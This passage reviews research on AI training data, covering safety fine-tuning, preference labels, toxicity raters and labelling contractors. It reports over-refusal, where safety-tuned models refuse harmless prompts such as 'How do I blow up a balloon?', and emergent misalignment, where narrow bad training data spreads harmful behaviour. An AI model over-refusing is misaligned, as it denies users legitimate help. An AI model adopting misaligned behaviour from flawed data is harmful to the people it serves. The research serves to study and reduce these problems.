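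The LLaMA model trained on 2,000 safety examples gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Researchers call this over-refusal. The first 500 to 1,000 examples had already removed much of the harm, so later ones improved safety less and caused more needless refusals. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports the same pattern and finds that small, carefully selected sets do better than large ones.

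The effect is stronger when the example set contains only harmful requests. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on such a set cut the success rate of one set of attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%. But the model also refused 74–84% of harmless prompts written to look like attacks, up from 20–22%, and about a third of plain harmless prompts, up from 4.5%.

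Kim and Kim illustrate the problem with two prompts, "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" If the example set contains a refusal of the first prompt and nothing like the second, it fits at least two rules, one that forbids helping to destroy buildings and one that forbids answering any request containing "blow up". More refusals about bombs and arson fit both rules equally well. A single example that answers the balloon question contradicts the second rule. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their set lacked such examples.

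Lu and colleagues explain why refusals spread to harmless prompts. Training a model to refuse one prompt also raises the probability that it refuses another, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes the two internally. They found that this similarity between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes was high at the start of training and stayed high throughout, so each additional refusal example made the model more likely to refuse either kind.

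They then added 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with proper answers, to the training set. They also tried using these look-alikes in a separate stage, before the model learns any refusals, to train it to represent them differently from harmful prompts. The table shows the share of 1,319 other look-alikes, from the OR-Bench collection, that each model answered.

| Model | 1,000 safety examples | Plus 250 look-alikes | With the separate stage |
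|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% |

Simply adding contrasting examples helped only one of the three models on these new prompts. Even after training on 250 look-alikes, the models answered only 74 to 84% of them, so a couple of hundred counterexamples do not reliably offset a thousand refusals. The separate stage worked better for all three models. It kept safety within two percentage points of the original for the two larger models and raised it for the smallest, but it lowered LLaMA-3-8B's scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning by two to six points.

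Kim and Kim reduced over-refusal without adding examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 general examples and the same 256 harmful requests each time, changing only the wording of the safe answers. The last two columns show compliance with harmful requests in two test collections, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Safe answer in training | Harmless look-alikes answered | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
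|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then the reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason, then the stock refusal | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

A model can easily learn to associate a stock opening such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" with a word in the request. To test this, Kim and Kim used the stock refusal only in answers to requests containing one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" prompts, down from 88%. It answered other harmless prompts about as often as before, except those about money, which it refused more often whichever word the researchers chose.

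The apology is only part of the cause. When every safe answer began with "Thank you for asking!" and then gave only the reason for refusing, the model answered just 44% of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If a fixed opening appears only with harmful requests, the model may learn to produce it in response to a single risky word.

In the same experiment with Mistral-7B, however, explaining instead of refusing raised compliance with the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct from zero to 6%, and to 8% when the reason named the act. A developer worried about a few very dangerous requests might prefer the stock refusal for those and explanations for the rest.

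### Checked labels against more labels

Preference data allow a much larger test of quality against quantity. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs of answers from public sources, each labelled to show the better answer, and kept 26 million after checking. Human annotators verified a small part under a strict protocol. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human verdicts as a guide, and reward models trained on the checked data filtered the rest.

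On an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced a reward model no better than the one trained on the small starting set. Adding checked pairs kept raising the scores. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times its size. After training on all 26 million pairs, the smaller model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the larger model.

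If the unchecked labels had contained only random errors, 12 million pairs should have averaged most of them out. Their failure suggests that many errors were systematic, or that the pairs repeated what the model had already learned. Liu and colleagues have some evidence of systematic errors. When they reversed the labels on rejected pairs that their checks had found to be the wrong way round and added these pairs to the training data, the average rose to 88.6. Reversing a group of labels improves their accuracy only if more than half of them were wrong.

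The gain also depended on what the annotators had to work with. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the starting model's score of 71.0 by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what a good answer to the request should contain increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, which included search engines and other tools, increased it to 3.2. The annotators labelled a different batch of data under each condition, and the batches themselves could differ by up to 0.6 points, so chance could explain the smallest gain but not the largest. Checking by language models alone, without human verdicts to guide them, added only 0.1 points.

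These scores cover correctness and style as well as norms, and norms may benefit less from volume. Liu and colleagues cite concurrent research in which more data improved reward models on objective questions but not subjective ones. Checking examples carefully may help where adding more doesn't, since Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.3 on a benchmark of real people's preferences, compared with 64.2 for the larger competing model. The base model mattered too. Training on the same 26 million pairs gave an average score of 79.3 with Qwen3-8B, 6.5 points lower than with Llama-3.1-8B.

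LIMA supports the same conclusion on a smaller scale. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 answers from an online forum, with and without filters for quality and style. ChatGPT graded the model's helpfulness on a six-point scale, and training on the filtered set raised the score by half a point. But as with ETHICS, filtering can remove the cases on which annotators disagree.

### When the few examples are bad

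Pretraining also makes bad examples more powerful. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a few thousand bad examples in one narrow task, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, can change how a model responds to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A plausible explanation is that the model's training text included careless and malicious characters as well as helpful ones, and the examples influence which ones it imitates.

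In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven, with some test questions drawing much worse answers than others. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted this activity in similar ways for the task's prompts and for unrelated ones, which may be how the misalignment spreads.

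Researchers tried different training schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well with less damage to the model's other behavior, but found no strong example. If that holds generally, a developer can't rely on the training procedure to limit the damage from bad data and has to check the data itself. This is practical for a small set, since one person spending two minutes on each example can read 1,000 in about 33 hours.

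A few mislabelled examples in an otherwise good set would not necessarily have the same effect, because they would not all push the model in one direction. A consistent fault that each reader mistakes for good practice is more dangerous. Held-out accuracy on the narrow task would not reveal the wider damage either, because it covers only that task. A developer therefore needs to repeat the general safety tests after training on even a small specialised set.

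### Writing the policy down instead

A model that has already learned many norms may not need labelled examples to show which one to apply, because the developer can supply a written policy with each input. OpenAI made its two gpt-oss-safeguard models for this purpose. They take a policy and a piece of content, and classify whether the content complies with the policy.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with others on three tests. In the first, a model reads several policies at once and gets credit only if its verdicts match the reference labels under every policy. The other two use existing collections of labelled content and report F1, which combines the share of the model's flags that were correct with the share of items that should have been flagged that the model did flag.

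| Model | All policies right | OpenAI's 2022 set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal policy-reading model | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The low figures in the first column partly reflect the strict scoring. For example, a model that is right about each of five policies 86% of the time, independently, gets all five right only 47% of the time. The difference between the first and last rows is more informative, because it shows that extra training in applying policies raised the larger model's score by nearly 14 points. Reading a policy well is therefore a skill that models have to learn.

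OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. It doesn't say how much better, so a developer can't tell whether the gain would justify the cost of labelling. Such a classifier could plausibly do better where a policy leaves many borderline cases undecided, because it can learn from thousands of labelled examples how the policy's owner decides them.

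A written policy is easier to update than a learned norm because its owner can change a sentence and apply the new version at once, while changing a learned norm requires new labels and new training. But a policy written by a narrow group produces the same mismatch as that group's labels, and test cases labelled by the people who wrote the policy will not reveal the mismatch.

A model that reads a policy takes more time and computing power than a small classifier, so it is hard to run on everything that passes through a large platform. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out content on the subject, then uses its internal policy-reading model to review what they find, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. The classifiers are set to miss as little as possible, because the policy-reading model never reviews what they miss.

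## Offensive speech and unsafe output: how judgements vary with the rater

Large platforms receive far more comments than moderators can read, so they rely on classifiers to find the harmful ones. To train a classifier, a developer usually pays a few crowdworkers, often called raters, to judge whether each comment in a sample is toxic, and uses the majority judgement as the label. "Toxic" is a loose term that covers insults, threats, hate speech and obscenity.

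If two of five raters object to a comment, the majority label marks it as acceptable and leaves out their objections. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 against majority labels but 0.73 when the outvoted raters' labels were also counted. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

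The lost votes may be label noise. But if the two objectors belong to the group the comment insults and the other three raters don't, the result is a mismatch error for the people the comment affects.

### Raters' beliefs and the kind of post

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were vulgar without insulting any group, and five were harmless posts in African American English (AAE), a set of dialects common among Black Americans. Earlier research had found that classifiers wrongly flag harmless AAE posts as toxic. Participants then answered questions about their attitudes. The table gives the correlations that were significant or nearly so, on a scale from −1 to 1.

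| Rater's trait | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | AAE posts, rated racist | Vulgar posts, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Raters with more racist beliefs were more lenient towards anti-Black posts and slightly harsher towards posts in African American English (AAE). A developer therefore can't correct for such a rater by subtracting their average strictness, because their bias runs in opposite directions for the two kinds of post.

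The raters' race mattered much less. Black raters found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups did not differ significantly on the AAE posts. Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in how offensive raters found the anti-Black posts, and race for about 1%, as calculated by squaring each trait's correlation with the ratings.

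The larger figure is partly a product of how racist beliefs were measured. The scale includes items on whether racial inequality exists, and someone who denies that it does is less likely to object to a post that plays it down. In a second study, closer to ordinary labelling, 173 people rated 571 posts, with only six ratings per post. People with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, and conservatives again rated AAE posts as more racist.

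Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with scores from Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. On anti-Black posts, the classifier's scores correlated with racism ratings at 0.29 for raters high in racist beliefs and 0.17 for raters low in them. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot, so it is weak evidence that the classifier had learned one group's view.

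### A survey of 17,280 raters

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 Americans, each of whom rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and all five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. The researchers deliberately oversampled comments likely to divide people, so disagreement would be rarer in a typical sample of comments.

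They then estimated how each trait changes the odds that a person calls a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. The last column converts these odds into percentages, assuming that an otherwise similar person in the comparison group flags 20% of comments.

| Trait | Change in odds | Comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | × 1.84 | 32% |
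| LGBTQ+ | × 1.64 | 29% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | × 1.48 | 27% |
| Parent | × 1.33 | 25% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | × 1.13 | 22% |
| Has seen toxic content online | × 0.78 | 16% |

Men and women did not differ significantly, nor did conservatives and liberals. The second result seems to contradict Sap and colleagues, but if conservatives are more lenient than liberals towards some kinds of post and harsher towards others, even large differences can cancel out in an average over all posts.

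Kumar and colleagues also tested a simple remedy. Perspective API gives each comment a score from 0 to 1, so a platform can let users choose the score above which it hides comments. The classifier matched people's wishes about what to see 37% of the time with one cut-off for everybody and 68% of the time with a separate cut-off for each person, which the researchers report as an 86% improvement. Cut-offs for demographic groups helped much less. Cut-offs by age group worked best, raising accuracy to 44%, while cut-offs by race made no useful difference.

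The improvement from personal cut-offs is less impressive than it looks, because the shared cut-off was so low that it hid nearly everything. The published figures imply that people wanted to hide about a third of the comments, so a program that hid nothing would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The researchers also apparently fitted and tested each person's cut-off on the same 20 comments, which favours the personal version. The comparison suggests that people within a demographic group want different comments hidden, but it doesn't establish that personal cut-offs work well.

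### A hundred raters for one conversation

With only five ratings per comment, a real division of opinion is hard to distinguish from chance in the selection of raters. Suppose 40% of a population would call a conversation unsafe. A majority of five random raters will call it unsafe 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a data set that researchers at Google and two universities built with enough ratings per conversation to avoid most such errors.

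DICES contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. In the smaller of its two parts, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations, answering questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 supplied 36,400 sets of ratings. The larger part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India.

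The researchers kept every rating instead of reducing them to one label, so a developer can see how the verdict would change if the ratings were combined differently or came from different raters. The smaller set has 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters. These groups are still small for comparing judgements of a single conversation. If 40% of the 23 Black raters call a conversation unsafe, the margin of error for the group they represent is about 20 percentage points.

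Which group of raters agrees most among itself depends on how agreement is measured. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine raters agreed with one another most by a standard measure of reliability, but White raters agreed most by two other measures, one of which was the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

### Generated images and thirty groups of raters

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended the approach to AI-generated images. Their data set, DIVE, pairs 1,000 prompts with the images generated from them. The researchers recruited at least 23 people for each of 30 groups, formed by combining two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. After they excluded careless raters, 637 people remained, and each image had about 32 ratings. Raters used a five-point scale to score how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others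 would find it.

The differences between broad groups were small. If one man and one woman rate an image, the woman has a 0.55 probability of giving the higher score for harm to herself, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 between Black and white raters and 0.503 between the youngest and oldest raters. When people estimated how harmful others would find the image, the figures for gender and race fell to 0.52 and 0.53. A developer who asks raters what would upset other people will therefore record less of the difference between groups than one who asks what upsets the raters themselves.

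Some differences between raters were clearer when the researchers combined demographic categories. They divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders, so a figure above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. The figure was 1.04 for the youngest raters as a whole, but 1.39 for young Black raters. Combining age and gender without ethnicity revealed no further significant differences.

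The type of image also mattered. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and looked for images that the first five would usually flag and the others would not. For South Asian, Latine and Black raters, they found 24 to 28 such images, or about 6%, among the 450 that raised questions of bias. The collection was chosen for its disputed images, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary use. The developer of an image generator would still want to know about these images, because one group regularly sees harm in them that the others miss.

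The images had already been rated by people trained in a safety policy. These policy raters and two automated classifiers missed many of the bias images that the DIVE raters flagged. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Rastogi and colleagues used the higher of each DIVE rater's two scores. They also didn't know the policy raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether those backgrounds or the training caused the difference.

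### Choosing a jury openly

When raters disagree, a classifier can match only some of their labels. Gordon and colleagues want developers to choose openly which raters the classifier should match. Their method, jury learning, starts with an example set that records who gave each label, then proceeds in four steps.

1. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new comment. It uses the comment's text and the annotator's past labels, much as a film service predicts a customer's rating.
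2. The developer decides who should sit on the jury, for example six men and six women, divided evenly between four ethnic groups.
3. The program fills the seats with random annotators who fit the description and predicts each one's rating. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up.
4. It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

Suppose a post on the neighbourhood notice board says that "the lads from the flats" have been stealing bicycles. Ratings run from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very toxic), and the board removes a post if the jury's verdict is 2 or more. The example set contains labels from homeowners and from tenants of the flats. The table shows three random juries for each of two jury make-ups.

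| Make-up | Homeowners' predicted ratings | Tenants' predicted ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 homeowners, 2 tenants | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 3, 4 | 1.83 |
| | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1.33 |
| | 2, 1, 0, 2 | 4, 1 | 1.67 |
| 2 homeowners, 4 tenants | 1, 0 | 3, 4, 3, 2 | 2.17 |
| | 2, 1 | 4, 3, 1, 3 | 2.33 |
| | 1, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2.00 |

The first make-up gives a median of 1.67, so the board keeps the post. The second gives 2.17, so the board removes it. Gordon and colleagues' program can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. If homeowners average 1 and tenants 2.8, a jury of three homeowners and three tenants averages 1.9 and still keeps the post, so reversing the first verdict takes a change of two seats. The closer a make-up is to the point where the verdict reverses, the more the decision depends on how the developer allocated the seats.

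Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries to judge whether comments were toxic. The share of non-white people was 2.9 times as high in these juries as among the example set's annotators, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. Using the juries changed 14% of the classifier's classifications. The model's average error in predicting individual jurors' ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone.

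Like reweighting, the method can't supply a view that none of the annotators hold. If only three tenants labelled comments, every tenant's seat goes to one of those three, however many juries the program draws. The 14% of verdicts that changed aren't proof that the new ones were better, because the moderators decided whose views should count. But a user who objects to a removal can at least learn which jury the board chose and argue for another, which they can't do when a majority vote has decided the labels before training.

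### What demographic categories leave out

Developers usually describe juries and rater pools by gender, race and age because these are easy to record, but such traits often predict an individual's judgements poorly. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2023 analysis of eight data sets found that traits such as age, gender, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. It also describes a 2023 study in which Orlikowski and colleagues added a component for demographic groups to a model that already learned from each annotator's labels. This did not significantly improve the model, which suggests that most of what it could learn about annotators was particular to each person.

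Even a person's past judgements may not predict their next one well. In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022), Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues used verdicts from "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum that supplied many of Delphi's cases. They treated 13,000 commenters as annotators and tried to predict 210,000 of the commenters' verdicts from their other comments.

Most of the models predicted a commenter's verdict correctly about 85% of the time when the training data included other people's verdicts on the same dispute. The best model did equally well for commenters who were not in the training data. On new disputes, accuracy was between 66.5% and 69.6%, below the 71% that would come from always answering that the poster was not at fault. The models did slightly better than that baseline on a measure that gives equal weight to both verdicts. Knowing what others had said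 about a dispute helped far more in predicting someone's judgement of it than knowing who that person was.

More data about each commenter helped a little. Plepi and colleagues grouped commenters by how many of their verdicts were in the training data (up to 463) and found a correlation of 0.19 to 0.22 between that number and the group's average accuracy. The number of verdicts therefore accounts for about 4% to 5% of the variation in accuracy between groups. The relationship is probably weaker for single commenters, because averaging removes much of the variation between individuals.

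Henderson and colleagues used comments from the same forum to test which kinds of personal information help a model predict a person's verdicts. Their best result on new disputes, 71.4%, came from giving the model the five comments by each person that most resembled the dispute. Five random comments gave 67.1%, and thirty similar ones gave 68.8%. Choosing comments that revealed a person's demographics, experiences, attitudes or relationships worked no better than choosing from everything the person had written. About 70% of all verdicts cleared the poster, so even the best model did little better than one that always cleared the poster would have.

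These results come from quarrels between family members or friends, in which few people have a stake as members of a group. Individual prediction seems to work better for toxicity, given Gordon and colleagues' lower error. This may be partly because some people are stricter than others about nearly all comments, which a model can learn from a few labels.

### When demographics do matter

A trait that barely predicts one person's answer can still change a group's judgement. Sap and colleagues found a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between Black and white raters of anti-Black posts. With a difference of that size, someone who knows only the race of two raters, one from each group, can guess which gave the higher score 58% of the time. If five raters from each group score the posts, the stricter group will have the higher average 68% of the time, and with fifty from each, 93% of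 the time. This is because individual variation cancels out in the average, while the difference between the groups remains.

Demographics best predict raters' judgements when the content concerns the raters' own group. In DIVE, ethnicity mattered most for images that raised questions of bias, and in Kumar and colleagues' survey, LGBTQ+ people were especially likely to notice threats. Direct experience sometimes predicts judgements better than demographics do. Having been a target of toxic content raised the odds of flagging a comment much more than belonging to an ethnic minority did.

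A developer can therefore balance a pool of raters by race, gender and age and still miss the relevant disagreement. If all the raters think that hate speech does little harm, they will be lenient towards anti-Black posts, whatever their demographics. Sap and colleagues recommend recording raters' attitudes as well as their demographics. In their second study they asked one question per attitude, which costs little compared with the labelling.

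### More items or more raters per item

DICES has 104 sets of ratings for each of 350 conversations, or 36,400 in total. The same number could have covered 7,280 conversations with five sets each. Which design is better depends on what the developer wants to measure.

Suppose the aim is one figure, such as the average harm rating of everything a chatbot produces. Let a be the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items, with the rest coming from disagreement between raters. Let c be the cost of obtaining and preparing an item, as a multiple of the cost of one rating. If different people rate each item, the number of raters per item that gives the most precise average for a fixed budget is

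K = √(c × (1 − a)/a)

Agreement between the DIVE raters was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a is roughly 0.24. At that value, the best number of raters per item is about two if a new item costs the same as a rating. It rises to about six if an item costs ten times as much because someone has to hold a conversation with the chatbot first. If items are free, the developer should get one rating per item and spend the whole budget on rating more items.

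A classifier learning a shared norm from noisy labels also gains more from new items, as the calculation for the three notice-board moderators showed. But a developer can't tell from one rating whether raters disagree about an item, and can tell very little from two or three. To find the images that South Asian raters flag and others don't, the developer needs many ratings of each image, including several from South Asian raters.

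Kumar and colleagues settled on five ratings per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. They counted how many ratings it took for the running average to come within 10% of the average of all ten. The running average was that close for 37% of comments after two ratings and for 78% after five. This test overstates how reliable five ratings are, because those five were also half of the ten in the full average.

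### Language models in place of missing raters

Recruiting people from thirty groups is slow and expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to answer as a member of each group would. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with Gemma, Google's 4-billion-parameter model. They gave it the same instructions as the human raters and told it to represent, for example, an Asian woman over 44. The correlation between its scores and those of the human groups was 0.024 without a demographic description and 0.23 with one. Adding examples of ratings made no overall difference.

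A correlation of 0.23 is far too low for the model to replace real raters. The correlations were similar for every group, between 0.22 and 0.25, so the increase may have come from telling the model to take a human viewpoint of any kind, rather than from its imitating particular groups. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do much better.

Without a description, models give answers closer to some people's than to others'. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* compared 11 models with 100 American annotators, who estimated how many people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry. All the models were closest to people under 40 who had never married and had no children, and most were closest to people with an income of $75,000 to $100,000. With so few annotators, some of these differences could be due to chance. The models also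 agreed with one another more than the people did, so replacing a panel of people with models would probably make opinion look less divided than it is.

High agreement between models is therefore ambiguous. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) used three language models to rate the safety of prompts based on DICES. They report a reliability of 0.87 and a low "demographic sensitivity" of 0.12, and treat both as strengths of the method. Consistent scores are useful for comparing two chatbots. But if real groups judge the prompts differently, ratings that hardly vary with demographics miss the differences that a developer would recruit those groups to capture.

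A developer can check a simulated group's ratings against those of real members. DICES has enough ratings per conversation for this, and *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people's answers, already uses it, with an average of 72 human answers per question. The check should include a deliberately mismatched description. If a model predicts young Black women's ratings no better when told to answer as a young Black woman than when told to answer as an older white man, the description has added no information about the group.

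## The contractors who labelled for chat assistants

The raters behind DICES and DIVE judged conversations and images so that researchers could study disagreement, whereas the contractors whom OpenAI and Anthropic hired in the early 2020s produced labels used to train the forerunners of assistants that the public now uses. A gap between the contractors' norms and the public's could therefore affect a great many people.

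### OpenAI's forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelled-data supplier Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers and, for about 33,000 prompts, ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. Each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons, so the reward model was trained on hundreds of thousands of them. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, which hid many of the cases where contractors would have disagreed.

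Candidates first took a screening test. The researchers checked how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better, aiming for at least 75% on both. They also graded the candidate's own answers to delicate prompts, and asked for which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge sensitive speech. OpenAI said it could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this last question to seek a range of backgrounds.

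Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, or about four people, and Americans made up 17%. The pool was international but mainly English-speaking.

The contractors' labels reflected OpenAI's instructions as well as their own norms. During training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers also answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. As with the dress codes, the same people could give different labels when asked a different question.

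### What screening for agreement removes

Screening for agreement with the researchers reduces label noise, because careless candidates often disagree with them. It also removes careful candidates who hold different norms, and the agreement score doesn't distinguish them from careless ones.

Suppose a test consists of yes/no items. Candidate A shares the researchers' norm but slips on 15% of items, and so agrees with them on 85%. Candidate B slips on only 5% but holds a different norm that gives the opposite answer on a quarter of the items. B agrees with the researchers on 72.5%, including a few disputed items where B slips and gives the researchers' answer by accident. With a cut-off of 75%, A passes and B fails, although B is more careful. Repeating some items would show this difference in care. If slips are independent, A would give the same answer twice on 74.5% of the repeated items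 and B on 90.5%.

It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's screening narrowed its pool. The company hired a second group from the same suppliers without the screening test. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened contractors. These figures give no sign that screening made the labels more consistent, but they don't prove that it failed, because the two groups may not have judged the same outputs.

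The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened contractors did. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups in the training data, so they had learned little that was peculiar to individual labellers. But all five groups came from the same suppliers, so the test could not show whether the models matched the preferences of other people, such as pensioners or people who speak no English. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors don't represent everyone who will use or be affected by the models.

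### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's researchers recruited workers in the United States who held Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, and later added others from Upwork. About 20 workers produced some 80% of the data. The researchers chose to assess workers by spot-checking how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, rather than screening for agreement. They reasoned that people who write well also judge well.

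At each turn, workers saw two replies from the model. In the helpfulness task, they chose the more helpful one. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. The two tasks produced about 162,000 comparisons. Anthropic told workers that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

The researchers and the workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, when random choices would give 50%. Some of the disagreement was label noise. Workers often preferred replies with broken web links, and would presumably have rejected those replies if they had checked the links. Some of the disagreement may also have been a real difference over what counts as harmful, but the overall figure doesn't separate this from the noise.

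This approach kept dissenting workers in the pool, but the pool was still narrow. Bai and colleagues had tried a wider, more international group, judged from spot checks that its work was worse, and stayed with Americans, although they had not studied the difference systematically. They also relied heavily on 20 people. If the within-person correlation is 0.05, as assumed for the notice board, labels from 20 people can never be worth more than 400 independent ones as a sample of a wider public.

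### What laboratories have disclosed since

Google disclosed more about its raters in the same period. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) published demographic tables for each group of workers on Google's dialogue model, including 116 who labelled for safety. They noted that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented and that the workers might not reflect the model's users.

Later accounts still depend on the papers from 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the InstructGPT paper to describe OpenAI's labellers because the company has disclosed little else. It adds that ChatGPT's users in 193 countries can now give feedback, which widens the range of people. But the users who rate answers are self-selected, and the number of countries doesn't show how much their ratings influence training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) also takes its examples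 from the laboratories' papers of 2019 to 2022, and finds that the reasons given for choices about annotators are often partial or missing.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) states that workers hired through data platforms compare outputs and test the models' safety, and that the platforms must pay them fairly. It doesn't say how many workers there are, or give their countries or ages. In *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI reported asking more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers to contested prompts, and compared their judgements with its written rules for model behaviour. The report describes the people OpenAI consulted about its rules, not those who label its training data.

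Language models have also taken over some of the labelling. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares outputs using written principles. The norms then come from whoever writes the principles and from the text from which the model learned what the words in them mean.

### Whose opinions a model's answers resemble

If annotators pass on their opinions, training should move a model's answers towards those of people like them. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested models' opinions with OpinionQA, a set of about 1,500 multiple-choice questions they built from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it, for the public and for 60 demographic groups. A model that always gives the same answer to a question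 therefore scores badly for a group that is evenly split on it, even though half the group's members would agree with the model.

Models trained without human feedback tended to be closest in their opinions to people with lower incomes, moderates and Christians. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to liberals, the well-educated and people with higher incomes. Santurkar and colleagues noted that these groups resembled the contractors in OpenAI's survey. The models poorly matched the opinions of some groups, including people over 65.

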